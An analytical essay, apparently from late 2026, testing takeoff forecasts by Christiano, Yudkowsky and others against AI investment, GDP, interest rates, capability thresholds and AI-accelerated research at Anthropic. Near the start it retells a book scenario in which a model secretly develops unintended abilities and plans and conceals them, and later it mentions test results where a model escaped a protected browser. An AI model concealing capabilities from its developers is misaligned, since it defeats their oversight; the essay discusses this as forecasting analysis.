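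The main reason to doubt Byrnes's forecast is Christiano's argument that well-funded researchers would first find and sell a weak version of the AI it describes. Byrnes has to assume that nearly all of these researchers are working on other approaches, or that the weak version is worth very little. His forecast would be wrong if language models themselves automated AI research and then reached superintelligence.

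Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a story of sudden change that does not require the economy to change first. A company runs its new model overnight on very hard mathematics problems, using an enormous amount of computing power. During the run, the model develops abilities and plans that the company never intended, and conceals them.

They offer the story as one of many possible illustrations, since they think it is easier to predict where superintelligence leads than how it arrives. This makes it hard to judge whether the book gets the order of events right. It gives no figures for growth or employment to compare with actual events, whereas Yudkowsky's 2021 exchange with Christiano produced at least some checkable statements.

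### A plan to make the economy change first

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit group behind *AI 2027*, published a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes what the group thinks should happen, rather than what might happen, as the earlier scenario did. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries.

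In the plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each can check that the other is complying. AI that already exists or improves slowly would still spread through the economy. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the plan, describe economic growth as "roughly doubling every year" despite the slowdown. They could mean that output doubles every year or that the growth rate does. Even if they mean the growth rate, it would rise from 3% to 48% in four years.

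People in this world would therefore live through an economic transformation years before superintelligence, much as Christiano expected in 2018. But Christiano thought investment and competition would produce this order on their own. Kokotajlo's group thinks competition between companies and countries is more likely to produce superintelligence first, so governments would have to intervene to give the economy time to change.

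## Investment, revenue and growth up to late 2026, set against the forecasts

By late 2026, technology companies were spending on AI at a rate that would have seemed implausible when Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021, while economic output was growing at about its usual pace. Several of the forecasts allow for both high spending and ordinary growth, but the figures count against some of the predictions made since 2021.

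### The money going in

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, do most of the spending. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) was about $410 billion in 2025, by the Financial Times' count. In April 2026 their plans for the year came to as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). At the end of October, The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) put the total at $750 billion, including about $220 billion from Amazon and up to $205 billion from Alphabet. That would be 83% more than in 2025.

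These totals are only a rough guide to AI spending, because they are based on plans, the companies often publish a range, and not all of the money goes on AI. After the April results, City AM's *Big Tech results* gave a total of about $650 billion.

Stock analysts expect even more. Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, a presentation for the investment firm Apollo, compare what analysts forecast for these four companies and Oracle in September 2025 with what they forecast a year later:

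| Year of spending | Forecast in September 2025 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $465 billion | $892 billion |
| 2027 | $495 billion | $1,131 billion |

The new 2026 figure is well above the companies' own guidance, so it is better evidence of analysts' expectations than of actual spending. In September 2025, analysts thought spending would barely grow in 2027, and they more than doubled that forecast within about a year. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that investors don't see very far ahead.

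The AI investment boom is large by historical standards but not unprecedented. Slok and colleagues estimate that investment by the biggest AI spenders will average 1.9% of US output between 2022 and 2029, if the forecasts for the remaining years are right. American railway building averaged 2.3% between 1865 and 1890, and the telecoms boom around 2000 averaged 1.1%. The railways changed the country enormously, but output never came close to doubling in four years.

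Some of the extra money is paying for higher prices. US prices for computers and related equipment fell for decades before the AI boom, but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*). Memory chips are especially scarce. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reported in April that Samsung's profit margin had reached a record 72% and that the company expected the shortage to get worse in 2027. Meta raised its budget that month partly because components cost more. If everything the four companies bought in 2026 cost 13% more than the year before, their 83% rise in spending would buy only 62% more equipment and buildings.

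### What AI earns

It is harder to find out how much AI earns than how much it costs. City AM reported in April that Microsoft's AI products were bringing in $37 billion a year, more than double the figure a year earlier. The number comes from Microsoft and is an annualised rate, calculated by scaling recent sales up to a full year. Microsoft also decides which of its products count as AI.

Figures for cloud computing sales are more reliable, because companies report them in quarterly accounts. Sales at Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, grew by 48% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and sales at Google's cloud division more than doubled, according to The Business Times. But these sales include ordinary storage and web hosting as well as AI. Adding up revenue across the industry would also count some money twice, since a customer may pay an AI developer, which then pays a cloud company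 for computing.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts Microsoft's capital spending for 2026 at $175 billion, nearly five times its AI revenue in April. Data centres last for years, so a company can sensibly spend this much if it expects sales to keep doubling. This means the investment boom depends mostly on expected revenue.

Christiano wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff was very likely if AI was earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before it transformed the economy. Import AI quoted an estimate of about $250 billion for the whole AI sector's revenue in 2025. If that doubled every year, it would pass $10 trillion early in 2031. At that rate, if superintelligence arrived any earlier, AI revenue would still be in the range where Christiano was unsure.

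### One quarter of American growth

The United States hosts much of the building and publishes detailed figures, so it should be one of the first places where growth from AI shows up. On 29 October, the US government's Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that output grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%. An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months.

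The revision came partly from new spending and partly from a lower estimate of inflation. Before adjustment for inflation, the Bureau's growth figure rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 5.6% to 6.2%.

Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) reproduces the Bureau's breakdown of the new figure:

| Part of output | Contribution to growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
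| Consumer spending | +2.78 |
| Fixed investment (buildings, equipment, software) | +2.10 |
| Change in stocks of unsold or unused goods | +1.64 |
| Government | +0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |
| Total | +4.28 |

Estimating AI's contribution to growth requires looking at both investment and trade. In the first estimate, business spending on information processing equipment had grown at an annual rate of 37.4%, as Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported. That figure could suggest an AI boom, but the trade line could be cited against one, since it is negative, mainly because imports surged.

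### Why estimates run from zero to 92%

Economists disagree widely about what share of American growth in 2025 came from AI spending. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) lists estimates of 92%, 39% and none. Goldman Sachs's economists called the effect "basically zero", while Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution of AI investment at 0.4 percentage points.

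Most of the gap comes from imports. GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it by adding up what people and companies buy, including foreign goods, and then subtracting imports. If an American company installs a $100 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so GDP doesn't change.

The Spokesman-Review cites an estimate that computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. So a $1 billion data centre whose computer equipment is all imported adds only about $250 million to American GDP, mostly through construction.

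The same arithmetic works for the third quarter. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, quotes an estimate by a firm of analysts that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth. The economics blog Econbrowser, in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that investment in computers and software added about as much as imports of computers and chips subtracted. If 1.5 points is right for both, then:

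- counting investment alone, AI supplied 1.5 of the 4.3 points, or 35% of growth;
- after subtracting imports, it supplied roughly nothing.

Even the net figure may slightly understate AI's contribution. Richter (2026), in *Economy Is Running Hot on Strong Consumer Spending Growth*, notes that some of the imported equipment was still in warehouses, which statisticians count as a change in inventories rather than as fixed investment. If this equipment accounted for a third of the 1.5 points, AI also added 0.5 points through inventories, and its net contribution was 0.5 points.

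Kommersant wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding back American growth. Subtracting imports only cancels equipment that the statisticians have already added elsewhere. The opposite mistake, overstating AI's contribution, is more common. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* calculates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to output over three quarters in which output grew by about 2%, but it doesn't subtract imports. The 65% share also changes whenever total growth is revised. After the November revision, output had grown by about 2.2% over the same period, so an unchanged 1.3 points would be 58% of growth.

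None of this accounting shows what would have happened without AI. Builders and engineers working on data centres might otherwise have built something else. Baker reports that investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. But people paid to build data centres also spend their wages, which raises output elsewhere. According to Econbrowser, this effect may be small, except for the construction of data centres and power stations.

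### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Christiano's four-year doubling can't come from construction alone, since spending raises growth only while it is increasing. The four companies' budgets rose by about $340 billion in 2026, or about 1% of the $33 trillion US economy. If all the building were in the United States and three-quarters of the money were spent on imports, the increase would add about a quarter of a percentage point to growth.

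Sustained growth has to come from using AI, and this would show up as rising productivity, or output per hour of work. Baker expected third-quarter productivity growth of slightly above 2%, well below the pace of the 1990s technology boom. The Bureau has since revised output upwards, which could bring the figure closer to 3% if working hours stay as first reported. But a single quarter is weak evidence, especially when companies may still be in the early, costly part of the productivity J-curve.

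Some growth also comes from the rising value of AI shares. Baker attributes much of the rise in consumer spending to households whose shares have gone up, because total wages rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year. This growth doesn't depend on AI doing any useful work yet, and it could reverse if share prices fell.

The longer record looks ordinary. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) page lists the quarterly growth rates for the past year. With the November revision, they are:

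| Quarter | Annual rate of growth |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3% |

Output grew by about 2.4% over the last four of these quarters, compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the final quarter of 2026. So the strong third quarter doesn't show that growth has left its usual range, and a similar quarter in 2025 came just before one of almost no growth.

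These swings would also hide a moderate effect from AI. Davidson calculated that automating a fifth of all work over ten years would add about one percentage point to annual growth. The Bureau revised its growth estimate for a single quarter by nearly that much in four weeks. Economists would probably need several years of data to be confident that growth had risen by one point, and longer to agree that AI was responsible.

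World output is growing at roughly 3% a year. To double in four years, it would have to grow at about 19% a year. In an economy of about $100 trillion, that means $19 trillion of extra output in the first year. The four companies' total budget for 2026 is 4% of that $19 trillion.

Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reports that, according to the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), world trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 and would have grown by about 4.6% without AI-related products. But the IMF also projected that a decline in AI investment could lower world output by 0.4% by 2028, which is about seven weeks of normal growth. By that estimate, the end of the AI boom would have a noticeable effect on the world economy, but the economy does not depend on the boom to grow.

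### How the 2021 predictions are doing

Christiano and Yudkowsky put no dates on most of their economic predictions, so many of them could still come true.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: a huge expansion of chip production drives up input prices "crazily" | Computer prices are rising after decades of decline, and memory is scarce | Right about the direction |
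| Christiano: Google alone spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Alphabet plans up to $205 billion of capital spending for all purposes | Not yet, but much closer |
| Christiano: the whole effort costs around $10 trillion | Four companies spend about $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026 | Open |
| Christiano: Nvidia's markup shrinks | Chips are scarce, but competition is growing | Open, with little sign of it |
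| Yudkowsky: a boom like this is "pretty darn prohibited" | Much of the boom is happening | Mostly against him |
| Yudkowsky: world output stays on trend | Growth is still roughly 3% | Right so far |
| Christiano: the world economy grows by 10% in one year before any catastrophe | It has not come close | Open |

**Spending and input prices.** Christiano deserves most of the credit for anticipating the rise in spending. He expected spending on AI and hardware research to reach the trillions before AGI, and capital spending, though a different measure, has clearly moved in that direction. The cumulative total is still far below $10 trillion. If the four companies and Oracle spend $1.1 trillion in 2027 and raise that by 50% every year, their total since the start of 2025 will reach $10 trillion in 2030.

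Yudkowsky could correctly reply that only part of Alphabet's budget has anything to do with automating research, since it also covers search, advertising and cloud customers, so the prediction about Google is still open. He had also said that more than $50 billion on one project would be only weak evidence for Christiano. But he ruled out the boom as a whole, including the pressure on input prices. Those prices are a fairly clean test, because computers don't start getting more expensive after decades of decline unless buyers want far more than factories can make.

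Christiano had also said that a sudden jump in research spending, to $1 trillion in a single year, would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. The four companies' budgets rose about 1.8-fold in 2026, and analysts expect a smaller proportional rise in 2027. This growth is fast enough to surprise the analysts, but it still leaves developers time to build and sell many systems as spending rises.

Christiano expected Nvidia's profits to attract rivals, who would then compete those profits away. Techzine reported in April that Google, the company Christiano had expected to compete harder, was going to supply its own AI chips to some of its cloud customers. But competition doesn't lower prices much when every chipmaker can sell all it makes. Rising computer prices don't show whether Nvidia's markup has grown or shrunk, because its suppliers also charge more for memory, so its markup could shrink while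 its prices rise. Samsung's margin suggests that the shortage has spread high profits to other companies instead of removing them. Christiano also predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, but that prediction has no end date or list of companies, so people could score it either way.

Yudkowsky's main economic forecast was that output would stay on trend, and so far it has. He gets little credit for this, because Christiano, who gave only a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, didn't expect growth to have taken off by 2026 either. As Kokotajlo pointed out, ordinary growth makes Christiano's order, in which large economic change comes first, unlikely if AGI comes soon, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 has learned very little from the GDP figures.

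The investment boom distinguishes between the two men's forecasts better than output does, but it also fits most of the more recent forecasts. *AI 2027* projected that the world's AI computing would cost about $1 trillion by late 2026 while GDP remained ordinary, and the four companies' spending over two years is about that much. Erdil and Barnett also expected enormous investment, and in Epoch AI's *GATE* model investment rises long before output. Christiano was right that AI would attract a great deal of money early. His further claim that this would transform the wider economy before the most capable systems arrived is untested.

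The boom is also relevant to Christiano's prediction, made in reply to Yudkowsky about regulation, that early growth would come from chips and data centres rather than from houses and hospitals. American companies are building data centres rapidly, while housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. This looks like the split Christiano described, but Baker blames the fall in housing on high mortgage rates, which would have hurt builders under any regulations.

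### Interest rates as a forecast

GDP measures past growth, but investors have reasons to act on growth they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise if people expected AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and those who expect to be dead by then have even less. Borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

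The standard formula for this is roughly

r = ρ + γg + h

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is expected growth, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance that everyone dies. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of death, 2% growth gives a real rate of about 3%, and 19% growth gives about 20%.

Interest rates could give advance warning even in Yudkowsky's scenario, where output stays on trend until everyone dies. If investors thought there was a 10% chance that nobody would be alive to collect on a ten-year bond, its interest rate would rise by about one percentage point.

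Even a small chance of very fast growth can noticeably raise the real interest rate. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% a year for the next ten years, then come to see a 10% chance of 20% a year in the last five. With γ at 1, the ten-year real rate should rise by about 0.6 percentage points. A rise of one full percentage point would require a chance of about 17%.

American rates have risen by about that much. Baker writes that the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rose by about one percentage point over the year to October 2026, and that most economists attribute the bulk of this to AI spending. But their explanation differs from the one in the formula, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres compete for savings and push rates up even if they expect no more than good profits from an ordinary technology. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft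 and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Baker isn't sure that AI is the main cause. He says investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep short-term rates higher in the near future. The Federal Reserve had good reason to do so. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that war with Iran had pushed up energy prices, that inflation had reached 3.6%, and that the Federal Reserve raised rates in September for the first time in three years. The ten-year rate is also nominal, so it rises when investors expect more inflation, even if the real rate stays the same.

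The timing suggests that the central bank caused at least part of the rise. Baker notes that mortgage rates rose by more than a point over the year, mostly in the two months before he wrote. That fits the September decision better than AI spending, which had been climbing for much longer. The rise in rates is compatible with investors giving transformative AI a modest chance, but it is poor evidence that they do. The real rate on twenty- or thirty-year bonds would be a better test, since a war or a single central bank decision should affect it less.

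Even a clear signal would show only what investors believe. Analysts' forecasts for 2026 spending were wrong by nearly half within about a year, and spending is much easier to predict than superintelligence. Investors also have trouble profiting from a transformation that only they expect, because a bet on higher interest rates pays off only if others change their minds while there is still time to spend the money.

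### Doubts about AI shares

Kokotajlo conceded in 2020 that the share prices of AI companies would be a much better indicator than GDP. In late 2026 the evidence from them was mixed. The Business Times reported that Alphabet's shares had their largest fall ever on 29 October, losing nearly $500 billion in market value, but Anthropic completed its record share sale in November. Late that month, The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) mentioned a recent selloff led by AI shares and reported economists' warnings that business investment could slow as investors questioned AI valuations.

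Lenders were already uneasy in July. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) described a warning from the credit rating agency Moody's that the spending plans could weaken the finances of six large technology companies. A rival agency, S&P Global, had just cut Oracle's rating to one step above "junk", the grade for risky debt.

Falling share prices don't necessarily mean that investors expect less from AI. Alphabet's fell after its advertising growth slowed and it admitted that it earns less from searches that use its AI mode, so people's use of the new product was part of the problem. Even if AI transforms the economy, competition could pass most of the benefit to customers, or a few newer companies could take the profits from older ones. The total value of all companies exposed to AI would be more informative than any one company's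 share price, but would still miss gains that go to customers.

A lasting fall in investment could still affect which change comes first. Bank of America estimates that the largest spenders will invest $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in, according to LaC News24. If investors refused to cover that gap, companies would buy fewer chips, progress that depends on computing would slow, and ordinary businesses would have longer to adopt existing AI. But a company short of money might give up on products that were slow to make money and use its remaining chips to automate its own research. The economy could then have less AI in use when AI reached the research threshold.

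## Which capability thresholds have been crossed, and what had changed in work by then

AI companies have declared several thresholds narrower than AGI crossed. Looking at how work had changed by the date of each declaration gives a partial test of whether large economic change will come before AGI. A full test isn't possible yet because nobody has announced AGI.

| Date | Threshold | Declared for | Basis |
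|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's "High" level, biology and chemistry | ChatGPT agent | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's "High" level, cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex | Precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's "Critical" level, cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research | No particular model | Forecast of future progress |

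In every case, the company that built the AI also decided whether it had crossed the threshold.

### Weapons and cyberattack

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025), OpenAI treated a product as having High capability in biology and chemistry for the first time. OpenAI wrote that it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

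Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the same product matched or beat people on about half of the office tasks in an internal OpenAI test. Taken at face value, that result would put AI well past the 20% of cognitive tasks at which Davidson starts measuring takeoff. But good results on a sample of a job's tasks aren't enough for a business to hand over the whole job, and early reviewers were less enthusiastic about the product than OpenAI was.

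A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. By the time it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach this level. Both High dates may be too early, because OpenAI acted before it knew whether the models had the required abilities.

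The evidence for the Critical level is stronger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, the first time the company had concluded this about any model.

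OpenAI based this on several tests. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Since it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

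A model reaches the Critical level if it can attack many hardened systems unaided, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement that Astra could also attack many other systems unaided.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. But it did not think the model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons.

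Crossing a danger threshold can also slow a model's spread through the economy. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security.

### Anthropic's research threshold

Automated research matters more to the order of events, because it could bring AGI closer while businesses are still adopting older systems. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

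Anthropic's policy allows two ways of meeting the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

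That explains why Anthropic could declare the threshold met one day after publishing a document that judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Acting on expectations makes sense for safety, because a faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it. But it makes the declaration's date harder to use as evidence, because Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

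OpenAI has not declared that any model has met its own, fivefold threshold. The company aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

#### What the outside evaluators found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

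*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much of the work people are paid to do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

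METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than double, but Anthropic's threshold doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling.

Even people with access to the evidence were unsure when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In August the company put the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it. By November the case looked stronger.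 Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, read her colleagues' report on the period up to October and thought Anthropic had by then crossed the threshold.

In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous assessment, partly for relying on a survey of too few people. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. Six months later, Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of such a speed-up.

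METR's figure of a 1.7-fold overall speed-up also changes the comparison with *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up progress on algorithms 1.5-fold in early 2026 and threefold in January 2027. If algorithms supply half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, METR's figure means that they were improving about 2.4 times as fast by October 2026. That is roughly on schedule, whereas Second Thoughts had earlier described the speed-up as far behind. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts reality several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough because test scores may not closely reflect improvements in algorithms, and METR's lowest estimate would leave almost no speed-up.

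Most people could not see any of this. One forecaster quoted by thezvi pointed out that the acceleration shows up only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic itself warned investors in October that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards, and in early November it added that this had already happened. The situation is similar in *AI 2027*, where a company's best systems speed up its research before customers can use them.

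### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* AI either led or collaborated closely with people in over 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

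Ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain so large a rise, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Anthropic calculated them from internal messages and documents, using AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this, so nobody can compare the figure with one from OpenAI or Google. The figure also doesn't show whether the 26% that Claude leads is the important part of the work. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

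In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly test scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. One measure they propose is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. Anthropic has published a similar comparison. In April 2026, its own use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly payroll for the first time (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, about a doubling every month. These figures cover the whole company rather than research alone, leave out pay in shares, and use a price that is presumably above what the computing costs Anthropic.

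The research figures are some evidence against Christiano's prediction that world output would double over a four-year period before AI could run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 by itself. Nobody has published a direct test, but Anthropic says that Claude already runs experiments, and economic growth is still ordinary.

These figures are also some evidence against the view of Erdil and Barnett, who expected AI to take over much ordinary work before it could take over research. Claude was doing a quarter of the work at one company, with people supervising, which is still far from a takeover. But its share had risen from almost nothing in six months, while employment in the rest of the economy changed much less.

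### Jobs and profits outside the laboratories

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, based on the same question in the Census Bureau's business survey, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would not be using AI until about 2031. Adoption could speed up, and the figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. But it also counts firms that use AI for very little, so it can overstate AI's importance.

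Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may be in the costly early stage of the productivity J-curve, or they may be passing the savings on to customers because of competition.

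The clearest sign of change in employment is among young people. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

Other economists dispute whether AI caused the gap. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would also hurt young programmers. Comparing jobs more and less exposed to AI can't easily separate these effects from AI's, since programming is among the most exposed jobs.

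Anthropic is an unusual but useful case, because it has had no shortage of money and has tripled its staff in a year. A study by two of its economists and two outside researchers found that juniors had fallen from 27% to 9% of its technical hires since early 2025. They used company records, a survey of managers and 17 interviews. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said that they were hiring less because of AI, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*

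High interest rates can't explain much of the fall in juniors' share of Anthropic's technical hiring, from 27% to 9%. But if that hiring tripled over the same period, Anthropic would have hired as many juniors as before, since 9% of 300 people is the same as 27% of 100. So AI can reduce the share of work that goes to beginners without reducing the number of jobs for them, as long as the employer is growing this fast, which few are.

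### Software: more code, few more users

Programming is the ordinary occupation where AI would be most likely to change output, because AI is very good at it, programmers adopt new tools quickly, and they need no factories. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the proportion of projects with signs of AI agents had more than doubled since late 2025, Anthropic found.

In a 2026 study, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

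The formula for complementary tasks gives a rough idea of why the gain shrinks. Suppose coding carries 36% of the weight in producing a release, and the rest goes to work such as deciding what to build, testing it and dealing with customers. Then

releases = 1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) = 1.3

so 2.8 times as much coding yields 30% more releases. Even unlimited coding would yield only about 56% more, unless developers moved the time they saved to the other tasks. The 180% is the study's highest figure, so coding's true weight may be larger.

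More releases don't guarantee more use, because people have limited time for new apps. Some of the extra programs may each serve only a few people. Download counts also exclude programs that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing software, so they understate the benefit. But an app that nobody downloads adds very little to output.

Gains shrink in a similar way inside Anthropic:

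| Measure | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer | more than 45 times | 2024 |
| Productivity, as judged by staff using the best internal model | about 12 times | the same work without AI |
| Pace of model improvement | about 1.9 times | before October 2025 |

The three rows cover different periods, and the middle one comes from informal polls and interviews, but the differences are too large for dates alone to explain. In June, when engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

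Limited human attention seems to be one cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents there spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions spent on setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

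These delays may not last. If an agent spends 80% of a session waiting, one that people trusted to continue alone could do up to five times as much in the same session. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further speedups in research, although Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Outside AI companies, customers still have to want the product, and better agents do much less to increase demand than to reduce delays.

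### Would AGI come in the same order?

AI crossed the narrow capability thresholds before work had changed much. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model that it believed could break into well-defended systems without help, while about a fifth of American firms used AI at all and its effect on jobs was hard to find outside one age group. Investment had already changed enormously, so anyone who counts spending as the change that matters would reach a different answer.

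AGI may not follow the same order, partly because each danger threshold measures a single skill. A model can be superhuman at finding security flaws but of no use to a hotel. AGI, by definition, can do nearly all cognitive work, so AI would probably become good at many ordinary jobs first, and businesses could adopt it for those jobs before it could do the hardest ones. Companies also set danger thresholds to give early warning, and OpenAI declared two of its three crossed before it was sure that its models had reached them.

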